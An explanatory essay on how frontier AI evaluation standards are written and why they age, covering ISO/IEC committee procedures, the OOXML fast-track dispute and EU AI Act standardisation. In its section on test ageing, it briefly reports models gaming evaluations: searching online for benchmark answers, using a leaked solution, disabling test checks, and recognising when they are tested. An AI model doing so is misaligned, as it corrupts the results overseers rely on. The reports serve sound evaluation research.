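# How to Keep Frontier AI Evaluation Standards Current Without Losing Rigour

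## What an evaluation standard contains and why it ages

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them test each new model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon or to break into computer systems. They cite the results when deciding whether to release the model and with what safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, which by October 2026 used the initials CAISSI) are among the government bodies that run similar tests. An evaluation standard is an agreed document that sets out how to test a model, how to report the results, or both.

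Agreement of that kind is at an early stage. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". Ten months later, NIST was asking for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much a model's help improves what people can do.

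Standards take time to write, and the models change in the meantime. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, said the main international standard on AI risk management took four to five years, which he called far too long. But a standard that a few people write in a month may contain mistakes, and people who weren't involved have little reason to accept it.

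### Standards, process standards and test specifications

The usual definition of a standard comes from Guide 2 (ISO/IEC, 2004), a general vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two of the three principal international standards bodies. The IEC's online dictionary, Electropedia, repeats the definition in its entry *standard* (2013), which defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". The document provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, with the aim of achieving the best order possible in its context. Electropedia's entry *consensus* (2013) describes consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, in which no important interested party keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue, after a process that tries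 to hear every view and reconcile the conflicts.

By that definition, much of what AI testers use is not a standard. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi mention a wider definition from the scholars Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, which includes rules that expert bodies set, whether or not those rules have legal force. Roberts and Ziosi find it too broad for their study, but it is more useful for comparing a formal committee with an industry consortium or a continuously edited web page, though the narrow definition carries the prestige.

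A process standard sets requirements that a process must meet to be fit for its purpose (Electropedia, *process standard*, 2013). The AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, for example, requires an organisation to have procedures for managing its AI work, such as risk assessments and reviews. The organisation chooses its own tests, so two laboratories could both conform to the standard and have no test in common.

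A test specification defines the test itself. The nearest term in Guide 2 is "testing standard", which covers test methods and sometimes sampling, statistics and the order of tests (Electropedia, *testing standard*, 2013). The issuer need not be a formal body. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from the Croatian standards institute HZN, notes that a technical specification may be a standard, part of one, or independent of any. For dangerous capabilities, the closest things in use are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A recent example is DualChem, which Scale AI published in October 2026 to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

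After 50 interviews with standards experts, Roberts and Ziosi concluded that AI, unlike many mature technologies, needs technical specifications beneath the formal standard to spell out what the standard means in practice.

### What a dangerous-capability test has to fix

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, drawn up with advice from 23 outside experts. The criteria apply to the report rather than the test, so a company could meet all of them with a bad test. But the tester must already have settled any detail that readers need to judge or repeat the test, so the list also serves as an outline for a test specification.

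The tester first states a claim about who might misuse the model, for what, and which capability would help them. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a small group of novices with about $15,000 wants to make a dangerous pathogen but lacks laboratory skill. The tester gives the model multiple-choice questions about laboratory troubleshooting. A score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, counts as strong evidence that the model lacks the capability. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it, because answering these questions is much easier than helping at a real bench.

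The specification then describes the tasks, including how many there are, their format, who wrote the answer key and who checked it. It also has to fix the model version, the safeguards switched on during the test, and the elicitation, meaning the work testers do to get a model's best performance. Elicitation includes the prompts, tools such as web search, the scaffolding (software that lets a model work through many steps), the number of attempts and the limit on computing time. Testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, involves so many additional choices that NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network of government institutes, leaves most of them to other documents.

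Scoring needs the same detail. If people grade the answers, readers need to know the graders' qualifications, whether the graders knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed with each other. If another model does the grading, the tester should compare its marks with those of human experts, because automated graders sometimes favour models from their own family.

The uncertainty in a test score depends on the number of questions. Suppose a test has *n* independent questions and the model answers a share *p* correctly. The standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. With 48 questions and a score near one half, the interval extends 14 percentage points each way. To reduce that margin to 5 points, the tester needs about 385 questions.

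Repeating the test does not remove this uncertainty. The invented model in STREAM averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a stated interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. That is roughly what 1.96 × 8.2/√10 gives, about 5 points each way. The interval therefore measures how much the average varies when the tester repeats the same questions, not how much it would vary with different ones. On a 48-question test the second kind of uncertainty could be nearly three times as large, so a specification that requires only "a confidence interval" leaves the tester with the important choice of which kind to report. In February 2026 NIST proposed generalised linear mixed models, which can treat differences between questions as a separate source of variation, and tried them on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks.

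Finally, McCaslin and colleagues want reports to include the best score as well as the average, since a single dangerous answer may matter more than a mediocre mean. They also want reports to include a human baseline or explain its absence, and to state what results would have changed the conclusion, any notable disagreement over interpretation, and how long staff had to consider the results before deployment.

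### How the parts go out of date

A score below the 60% line is strong evidence of safety, but a score above it is weak evidence of danger, so the tester then needs a harder test. Ordinary progress in models makes even a well-designed test less useful.

Several biology benchmarks have already reached that point. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Justen that scores on PubMedQA and the biology parts of MMLU and WMDP had levelled off well below 100%. Justen took this as a sign of saturation (models had got about as far as the test allows) and of errors in the underlying data. The errors make saturation harder to spot, because a plateau at 85%, say, seems to leave room for improvement when there may be none.

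Leaks are the second problem. Developers train models on web text, so once a test is published, later models may have seen the questions. Keeping the test secret helps. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that a NIST programme launched in July 2026 uses test data that developers have not seen. But keeping a test out of the training data is no longer enough, because models with tools can look for answers during the test. CAISI's staff found models searching the internet for walkthroughs of Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. In another case, agents found a solution that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. NIST points out that a model can find answers online even when the test is newer than the model.

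Scoring rules also age, because the people who write them guard against the tricks they can think of, and stronger models find others. NIST describes models that crashed a server with a generic denial-of-service attack when the task was to exploit a particular vulnerability. Others passed coding tests by disabling the checks or adding code that only served to pass the test. The scores from such runs overstate the skill being tested, although the runs may reveal a different skill that should concern the testers.

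Better prompting and tools raise scores without changing the model. A 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, which McCaslin and colleagues rely on in 2025, found that single techniques, such as training a model to use tools, could raise benchmark results enough to rival those of significantly larger models. This matters most for open-weight models, since anyone can keep improving them after release. A specification that fixes one year's prompts and tools gives repeatable results, but a year later it probably underestimates what a determined user could get out of the same model. Asking for "the best available" elicitation instead keeps the specification current, but two testers may then get different results because one tried harder.

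Models can also recognise tests. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human baseline 0.92. This weakens the assumption behind most tests that a model's conduct in the test predicts its conduct outside it, although the study does not show that models behaved differently when they recognised a test. The next model may also recognise a test environment that earlier models took for real use.

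The parts of an evaluation standard age at different rates. A description of who might misuse a model can stay useful for years, and McCaslin and colleagues prefer human baselines partly because human performance changes less than the latest model's score. Definitions last even longer; ISO/IEC confirmed Guide 2 as current in February 2026, more than 21 years after publication. Tasks, elicitation and scoring go out of date fastest, and these are the parts a process standard leaves out.

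### Rigour and legitimacy

Three measures serve to compare the ways of writing such standards: rigour, legitimacy and speed.

Rigour means technical quality, which requires that the tests measure what they claim to measure, that other people can repeat them, that the results come with their uncertainty, and that the whole has survived informed criticism. Some of this is possible at short notice. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, July 2026), a joint assessment of a Chinese model's hacking skills, gives 95% confidence intervals on a benchmark for developing exploits. But confidence intervals don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites that year's International AI Safety Report as finding that current evaluations often fail to anticipate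 real-world performance. Informed criticism exposes such errors, but it takes time.

A standard is legitimate when the people it affects have grounds to accept it, such as open participation, balanced interests, stated reasons and a right of appeal. Most standards are voluntary, so few people will follow one without such grounds. To establish legitimacy, ISO uses strict voting rules, while the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, works by "rough consensus". From around the 1980s, small consortia of companies set standards faster by leaving out much of the wider deliberation.

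In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (*Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, 2026), Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI evaluations borrow the authority of standards without having gone through a standards process. In other technical fields, people first deliberate and agree on a standard, then use evaluations to check whether products meet it. In AI, the evaluation comes first, and companies and officials then speak of it as though it were the standard. It gains a standard's reputation for neutrality, expertise and working equally well for everyone, without the procedures that earned that reputation. The companies that sell the models also design many of the tests, and because there is little agreement on which evaluation suits which purpose, a company can pick the ones that make it look good.

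The evidence in the essay mostly shows how people talk. Abdu and Jacobs quote OpenAI's description of itself as "leading the way in safety", and cite the US government's decision in June 2025 to turn its AI Safety Institute into a Center for AI Standards and Innovation with evaluations at the centre of its work. The essay contains no case in which a regulator accepted a poor test because somebody had called it a standard.

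STREAM is a fair test of the essay's argument. The S stands for "Standard", but eight authors wrote it and chose its reviewers for their expertise. There was no vote and no recognised body approved it, so it does not qualify as a standard under Guide 2. The essay's point about borrowed authority therefore holds, but its description of evaluations made "in isolation and with little concern over conflicts of interest" is too negative for this case. The authors came from several organisations and sought comments from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They also labelled the result version 1 and warned that it might contain errors.

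Abdu and Jacobs doubt that turning evaluations into standards would solve the problem, because a test reflects choices about whose safety counts, and making it more official could make those choices harder to see. They still want standards to come before evaluations, with the public interest represented when both are drafted. Writing the standards first takes months, during which companies keep releasing models.

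### Speed and content age

The speed of standard-setting can be measured in three ways. Time to first version is how long testers wait before any standard exists. The revision interval is the time between editions. Content age is the time since the technical content of the current edition was fixed, and it is the measure that matters to someone running a test today.

Suppose a standard's authors fix its content *F* months before publication and replace it every *R* months. The content is *F* months old at publication and *F* + *R* months old just before the next edition. Its age rises steadily in between, so the mean age in use is *F* + *R*/2. With *F* = 12 and *R* = 60, roughly a formal standard on a five-year cycle, the mean is 42 months. With *F* = 2 and *R* = 6, it is 5 months. Content that is 42 months old in December 2026 dates from June 2023, three months after GPT-4 was released.

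Converting months into model generations requires deciding which new models needed new tests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In April 2026 it released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations only. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* recounts that Anthropic had first found the model could detect severe vulnerabilities in every major browser and operating system. A generation lasts about 5.5 months if both later releases count as new generations, or 11 months on a stricter count that includes only Mythos. These are one company's dates, and a standard that covers every developer's models would face new models more often.

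| *F* (months) | *R* (months) | Mean content age (months) | Generations of 5.5 months | Generations of 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60 | 42 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 60 | 32 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 6 | 15 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Even on the generous count, the five-year standard is on average almost four generations behind. The middle rows show the effect of each delay separately. Cutting the final stage from twelve months to two, while still revising every five years, saves only 10 months. Revising every six months but keeping the twelve-month final stage saves 27 months, though work on each edition would have to start before the previous one was out.

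The formula assumes that each revision renews the content. If a committee reviews a document and confirms it unchanged, the content keeps ageing, which is harmless for a vocabulary but serious for a set of hacking tasks. Mean content age also cannot fall below *F*, however frequent the revisions. In a formal standards body, much of *F* is the months members spend commenting and voting on a settled text, so shortening it leaves less time for the people whose agreement gives the standard its authority.

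## The ISO and IEC committee route and its fast track

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint committee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). According to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42's work includes basic terminology, data, governance and the testing of AI systems. The members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in the UK and DIN in Germany, and each country has one vote. In 2025, Roberts and Ziosi reported that SC 42 had 45 participating members, which are expected to vote, and 25 observing members.

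Governments take ISO and IEC standards seriously partly because of trade law. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade encourages countries to base their technical rules on international standards. A WTO committee has set six principles for deciding whether a standard counts as international, including openness, transparency, and impartiality and consensus. ISO and IEC run their procedure to satisfy those principles, which helps explain why it has so many steps.

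### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC set out the steps in the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, which they have just rewritten (ISO/IEC, 2026). In a May 2026 circular, ISO told its members that the new edition would take effect on 5 October, except for the review rules, which apply from May 2027 (ISO, 2026).

| Stage | Time allowed | Who decides | Threshold | What it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
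| Proposal | 12-week vote, or 8 if the chair agrees | Participating members | Two-thirds of votes, plus experts from at least five countries | Projects that few countries want or will work on |
| Preparatory | No fixed period | Working group of experts | Consensus | Technical mistakes that specialists can see |
| Committee | 8 to 16 weeks of comment on each draft | Chair, judging participating members' views | Consensus; in doubt, a two-thirds vote | Countries' objections to the content |
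| Enquiry | 12-week vote | All national bodies | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against | Objections from outside the committee |
| Approval | 6-week vote | All national bodies | Same as enquiry | Errors that crept in during revision |
| Publication | 6 weeks | ISO and IEC central offices | None | Slips in the final copy |
| Review | Within 5 years of a first edition | SC 42 | Committee decision | Outdated content |

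A country that opposes a proposal has to say why, or its vote doesn't count. Five countries must also provide experts, which stops the committee from starting work that members approve of but too few are willing to do.

Countries nominate the experts who write the draft, but the experts act in a personal capacity. Most of the argument about content should happen in the committee stage. The committee has to respond to every comment, and it circulates new drafts until the chair judges that there is consensus. A country that keeps objecting has a right to be heard and can appeal, but it has no veto. The chair can skip this stage if the experts already agree. That saves months, but countries lose the round of comments in which they can most easily change the text.

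At the enquiry stage, ISO explains, national bodies circulate the draft as widely as they can at home and base their votes on the comments. Because the threshold has two parts, countries outside SC 42 can block a draft that two-thirds of the committee supports. The text is already frozen when the approval vote begins. A country that spots a technical mistake at that point can vote against the whole document, but if the document passes, the comment is held until the next review. If a draft passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes, the committee skips the approval vote.

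These periods limit how current a standard's content can be at publication. The enquiry vote takes 12 weeks, the committee has up to 16 weeks to revise the text, the central office has up to 12 weeks to send it out, and the final vote and publication take six weeks each. A draft that uses all of that time is published 52 weeks after the enquiry vote opens. The committee can still make technical changes during the revision, so some of the content may be only about half a year old at publication.

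People check the text by reading it, which is enough for a vocabulary, but some mistakes in a test specification only appear when several laboratories run the test and compare results. ISO/IEC allow such trials and do not count the time they take towards a project's deadline, but the committee decides whether to hold them.

Each standard has a "stability date", which the committee proposes while the text is a draft. By that date the committee has to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the document. A first edition's stability date can be at most five years away, and each later confirmation can last up to 12 years. The committee can start a revision at any time. It can use the quick correction procedure only to fix errors and ambiguities, not to update old content. If a document will need frequent changes, the committee can ask for a maintenance agency or keep the standard as a database. Either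 might suit a list of test tasks better than a five-year edition.

### SC 42's record on AI standards

ISO approved ISO/IEC 23894, a 26-page guide to AI risk management, as a project on 6 June 2019 (ISO, 2023). The British copy of the enquiry draft, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 23894. Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Risk management* (2022), came out for comment on 21 January 2022, and the finished standard was published on 6 February 2023 (IEC, 2023). The whole process took 44 months, a little less than the four to five years that Meserole complained of, although ISO starts counting only once members have approved the project. Publication came 12 and a half months after the enquiry draft, close to the 52 weeks in the current rules, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in between.

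ISO and IEC now automatically cancel any project that has not reached the enquiry stage after 30 months or the approval stage after 36, unless the committee obtains a single extension of up to a year. ISO/IEC 23894 would probably have needed the extension under this rule, because BSI's copy of its enquiry draft went out after about 31 and a half months.

ISO/IEC (2023) published the management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, on 18 December 2023. If SC 42 waits the full five years, it will review both documents in 2028. They are process standards, so going that long without revision does limited harm.

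Testing is harder, and SC 42 is working on the ISO/IEC 42119 series to address it. ISO/IEC (2025) put part 2, an overview of testing AI systems, to an eight-week vote that closed on 4 August 2025, and ISO (2025) published it that November. Part 2 explains how to apply an existing series on software testing to AI, choosing test methods according to the risks. Part 3 covers verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, reports that part 3 cites its benchmarks as examples.

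Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. ISO/IEC registered the project on 15 April 2025. Sixteen months later, in August 2026, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, still listed it as an approved work item, meaning it had no committee draft. Sixteen months is between one and a half and three model generations, on the two counts used earlier. Part 8, on assessing systems that generate text, was at the same stage in June 2026, according to ISO, although a working group had prepared a draft. Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems* reports that Singapore proposed part 8 at an SC 42 meeting. It is supposed to build on part 7, so a delay to part 7 may hold it up.

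Even when finished, part 7 would leave out most of what a test specification needs. It covers only "technology-agnostic guidance" on terminology, how to choose objectives and ways to attack, and how to plan and run the exercise.

### What standards experts told Roberts and Ziosi

Roberts and Ziosi judged how well formal bodies can handle advanced AI by asking their 50 interviewees about one issue, fairness in large language models. They chose people who use standards and people at rival organisations as well as people who write standards, because the writers have an interest in writing more of them. The interviewees respected the formal bodies' reputation and procedures but described four problems.

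Adoption is low, although companies have begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, which the interviewees considered an exception. Unlike a computer network, a language model works without common standards, so companies need pressure from regulators or customers to adopt them. European law may provide that pressure, since some ISO texts will become European standards. Interviewees also felt overwhelmed by overlapping documents from consortia and government institutes, and worried that a certificate would lose its value when the model changed.

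Standards committees are used to settling disagreements on technical grounds, which is hard to do with fairness. For example, one interviewee said it would be illegal in the UK to apply the American "four-fifths rule", under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most favoured group's.

One interviewee contrasted people whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Some said that large companies place experts in several national committees, which matters because each country has one vote. OpenAI and several other developers were largely absent, so the committee may lack the people who know the newest models best.

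The fourth problem was speed. ISO standards took 18, 24 or 36 months at the time, depending on the track the committee chose. ISO has since abolished the tracks and kept a single 36-month limit. Some interviewees added that efforts to widen participation had slowed the work. People who could attend only some meetings joined late, reopened questions on which the group had nearly agreed, and sometimes misunderstood the procedure.

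This last finding matters for any attempt to be both fast and inclusive, but the evidence for it is thin because it rests on what "some participants" remembered. Roberts and Ziosi don't say how many there were or how many weeks the newcomers added. A newcomer who reopened a question may also have found a mistake that the regulars had missed, and an interviewee who wanted to finish would be likely to remember that as a delay.

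Roberts and Ziosi acknowledge that a single case study cannot represent the whole field, and fairness is an unusually contested choice. Countries disagree about what counts as fair hiring. They are less likely to disagree about whether a model has broken into a server, though they may well disagree about how much of that ability is acceptable. The problem with values therefore probably applies only in part to dangerous-capability tests. The problem of speed applies more fully, because ISO/IEC 23894, which covers risk management in general, took longer than any of the tracks allowed.

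Their conclusion is that formal bodies should leave detailed, fast-changing tests to others. The formal bodies do, however, have quicker procedures of their own.

### Technical specifications and publicly available specifications

A committee can publish a technical specification when a subject is still developing. The specification skips the enquiry stage, so only the committee's participating members vote. The vote lasts eight weeks, and two-thirds of them have to agree. Two technical specifications may offer competing solutions to the same problem. The published part of the 42119 series on testing AI systems took this route, and SC 42 plans the same for parts 7 and 8. The route removes a vote but leaves the committee with all of the drafting, as part 7's slow start shows.

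A publicly available specification, or PAS, is for urgent needs. Participating members vote on it over eight weeks, and a simple majority approves it. The committee may write the document itself or take one that an outside organisation has already published, in which case the chair can start the vote without a separate committee decision. A PAS lasts at most six years, then lapses unless the committee converts it into another kind of document. For a finished test specification from a consortium or a government institute, this looks like the fastest way to an ISO label, but a PAS carries less weight than a full international standard.

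The fast track let certain outside organisations send a finished document straight to the enquiry vote, after which it could become a full standard. Roberts and Ziosi warn that such shortcuts invite companies to capture the process, since fewer people examine the text. In 2007 and 2008, however, a great many people examined one fast-tracked document, and the resulting dispute reached the governing boards of ISO and IEC.

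### Office Open XML

Office Open XML (OOXML) is the file format of Microsoft Office 2007. Microsoft took it to Ecma International, an industry consortium, which published it as a standard of about 6,000 pages in December 2006 and submitted it to the ISO/IEC fast track the same month.

Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008) reproduces a memo by Alan Bryden and Aharon Amit, the heads of ISO and IEC, describing what happened next. National bodies had 30 days to report contradictions with existing standards, and 20 replied. One complaint was that ISO already had a standard for office documents, the OpenDocument Format (ODF). Google (2007), a competitor of Microsoft that had built ODF into its products, argued that OOXML and ODF were incompatible. The joint committee's secretariat and central office staff left the matter to the national bodies and opened a five-month vote.

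The fast-track ballot on OOXML closed on 2 September 2007, and the proposal failed. It needed approval from two-thirds of participating members and 75% of all national bodies that voted, but it got 53% of participating members and 74% of the 87 national bodies. The voters submitted about 3,500 comments.

At the time, a failed vote did not end a fast track. Cover Pages, a reference site on document formats, carried ISO's explanation that a resolution meeting would look for changes that might persuade countries to withdraw their negative votes. Ecma drafted 1,027 responses to the comments. *Standards Body Weighs Microsoft's Competing Format For Document Sharing* (Mara, 2008) reported that delegates from 37 countries met behind closed doors in Geneva for five days in February 2008. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34, the subcommittee that organised the meeting, explained that delegates would decide only on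 individual changes, not on whether to approve or reject the standard. With seven hours of work a day, they had about two minutes for each response.

They discussed 67 of them, by South Africa's count. Brazil counted 189 that the meeting dealt with in some way, mostly in block votes without discussion, and 838 that delegates settled by a default vote at the end. Microsoft's *Narrative of the ISO/IEC DIS 29500 BRM meeting* reports that the delegates accepted those 189 and all but 13 of the rest, or 825, which matches Brazil's count.

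Countries then had until 29 March to change their votes, and enough did for the standard to pass. Approval rose to 75% of participating members and 86% overall. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but Bryden and Amit recommended taking the appeals no further, and the boards of ISO and IEC agreed. The standard appeared in November 2008, 23 months after Ecma had submitted it, only one month less than the 24-month track for an ordinary standard.

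#### Defects in the text

The first vote exposed many defects in the text that Ecma had submitted, as an enquiry vote is meant to do. Checking the repairs was much harder. During the Geneva meeting, Frank Farance, who led the US delegation, predicted that a standard adopted in its current form would contain hundreds of defects. Voters could not easily test this prediction because they had only the original text and a list of editing instructions.

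Under the rules, a final text was due within a month of the meeting. South Africa and India complained that nobody had circulated one by late May. Bryden and Amit conceded this but said it was irrelevant, since the vote concerned the original text and the agreed changes. They may have read the rules correctly, but voting without a final text is a weak way to catch mistakes. It would be even weaker for an AI test, because a small change to a scoring rule can alter every result, and the easiest way to find out is to run the new version.

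#### Damage to legitimacy

The appeals would have had some merit even if all 1,027 responses had been correct. South Africa's standards body wrote that the block voting had made countries sign "a blank cheque", and that large multinational organisations could sway many national bodies at once. Brazil's delegates said the chair had refused, for lack of time, to let them present a proposal they had spent the week preparing with other delegations. India pointed out that it could not reasonably appeal against the content of a text it had not seen. Venezuela objected to the influence of multinationals on both sides of the dispute.

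The defenders had good arguments too. The delegates had chosen the default vote themselves, by 29 votes to none with two abstentions, and according to Bryden and Amit they had discussed every item that a country named as a priority. Microsoft's *The Open XML Ballot Resolution Meeting (BRM) Was An Unqualified Success* argues that Ecma and the national bodies had settled many issues before the Geneva meeting. If so, the count of 67 discussions is a poor measure of the scrutiny. Microsoft's *Open XML Will Have A Ballot Resolution Meeting* accepts that OOXML faced a higher bar than ODF, but suggests that ODF had passed easily because few people were interested in it at the time. That is a fair point, since a unanimous vote may only mean that nobody read the text closely.

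Only four of the 87 national bodies appealed, and Brazil technically had no right to, because it was not a participating member of the parent committee. Bryden and Amit replied to several of the complaints that the countries had judged the matter themselves by voting. That answers the charge that somebody broke the rules, but not the charge that the rules gave people too little time. They did concede that South Africa had made "many valid points" for the future.

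### The fast track since October 2026

The new Directives replace the fast track with an "adoption process". A participating member, the committee's secretariat or a partner organisation can propose an existing document, and a consortium can apply for the right to submit its own. The participating members first hold a four-week vote on whether to begin. If two-thirds approve, the usual 12-week enquiry vote follows.

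A resolution meeting can no longer fix a fast-tracked text. If the text fails the enquiry vote, or passes but needs immediate technical changes, the fast track ends. The document can then continue only through the ordinary stages, and only if the submitter chose that option at the start. Comments that can wait are kept for a future revision. Under these rules, OOXML's fast track would have ended in September 2007.

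The process could take about five months for a short, well-tested specification: four weeks, 12 weeks and six weeks for publication, or 22 weeks in total. If a consortium submitted a new version every six months, with fresh content each time, the content would be about eight months old on average, compared with 42 months for a formal standard on a five-year cycle. But each new version has to go through the whole adoption process again. National bodies would have a ballot open for 16 weeks out of every 26, and they could only accept or reject the text, not improve it.

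## European AI Act standards made under a deadline

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extensive duties on companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those that help employers hire or help run critical infrastructure. The Act states what these systems must achieve, and the EU asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards with the technical detail. ISO and IEC mostly set their own timetables, but CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish before the duties took effect in August 2026.

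These standards cover high-risk AI systems and do not supply tests for frontier models. The Act also allows for standards on general-purpose AI models, which include frontier models. By October 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, had not requested any, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. For those models, the Commission instead refers companies to a Code of Practice. The high-risk standards are still useful evidence of what happens when a formal standards body has to hurry.

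### From request to presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU product laws have set only the essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission explained how this works in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The Commission sends a request to one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations. Experts appointed by the national standards bodies then write the text. Commission officials attend the meetings and comment on drafts, but they do not write the text or vote. The national bodies vote twice, much as they do at ISO. The first vote is the Enquiry, during which anyone can comment through a national body. The text is then revised, and the national bodies vote on it again in the Formal Vote.

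The Commission then checks the standard against the law and its own request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, regulators presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity spares the company having to prove that its own method is good enough. Companies can choose other methods, but as European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (September 2025), a standard may in practice be the only way to show compliance.

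A mistake in a cited standard therefore has legal consequences. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and had ruled in 2016 that the Commission must monitor their drafting in detail. If the European Parliament or a member state objects to a cited standard, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

The Commission's reviewers use a checklist to assess, for example, whether a standard's requirements leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether its tests are reproducible. In February 2025 about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the AI drafts. They found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

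The Commission also considered whether companies could use ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, to meet the Act's rules on quality management. It decided they could not, because the standard and the Act use different concepts of risk and require a management system for different purposes, so the Europeans had to write their own standard.

### The missed deadlines

That work fell to JTC 21, a joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC had set up in June 2021. The Commission requested the standards on 22 May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which JTC 21 missed. The AI Act was still a proposal when the Commission made the request, and its final text did not appear in the Official Journal until 14 months later.

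In June 2025 the Commission issued a new request. The Parliament's research service gives the new deadline as August 2025 and reports that JTC 21 missed that one too. JTC 21's secretariat gives it as August 2026, in a presentation that circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). By August 2026 JTC 21 had finished only one standard, so it was late whichever date is correct.

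The secretariat blamed the delay partly on these being the first standards of their kind and partly on the time it takes to reach consensus. It added that many of the experts who joined were new to drafting standards, a complaint some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees had also made about ISO. At JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, the Commission's representatives linked the delays mainly to a shortage of technical expertise. Both explanations may be right, because a committee can have plenty of members but too few who can write the difficult parts. About 200 people registered for the Copenhagen meeting, while the group working on datasets was still asking for contributions.

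### The October 2025 measures

On 30 September 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, postponed any new JTC 21 project that the Commission had not requested. At a meeting on 14–16 October, they adopted two emergency measures intended to make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the first measure. JTC 21 was to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". The announcement did not name the six drafts. The second measure allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without a Formal Vote if the Enquiry vote was positive.

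Leaders of several of the AI standards objected within days. They argued that handing drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). The same day, MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported CEN and CENELEC's reply that the decision was exceptional and meant to deliver the standards on time. They also pointed out that every draft would still go to its working group and then to a public Enquiry.

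CEN's guidance for voters, *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, partly supports the project leaders' objections, though they also stood to lose control of their drafts. It lists three points at which CEN checks for consensus: in the working group before a draft moves on, at the Enquiry, and at the Formal Vote. The first emergency measure weakened the check in the working group, which would now comment on a text that other people had finished. The second measure could remove the Formal Vote. If JTC 21 skipped that vote, comments at the Enquiry would no longer change the text before publication.

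ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) gives a calmer account. ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, leads a JTC 21 task group that tries to widen participation. The November issue reported that some experts had expressed concerns, and that the committee's chair had worked with the project leaders on an implementation plan that took those concerns into account. ETUC did not describe the plan, so it is hard to tell how much the project leaders gained. The December issue reported that the Commission supported the measures and that JTC 21 had a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments.

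The committee's working group on risk management had already set aside earlier contributions to a catalogue of risks so that it could finish the main standard sooner, and it planned to return to them in 2026. It still had more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the main text.

### What happens to a technical objection

Suppose an engineer in Spain reads a draft during the Enquiry and notices that two laboratories could follow one of its tests correctly and get different results. She sends a comment through the Spanish standards body. On the normal route, the working group considers the comment and revises the draft if it agrees. If it rejects the comment, Spain can vote against the final text, and under CEN's guidance this is a proper reason to do so.

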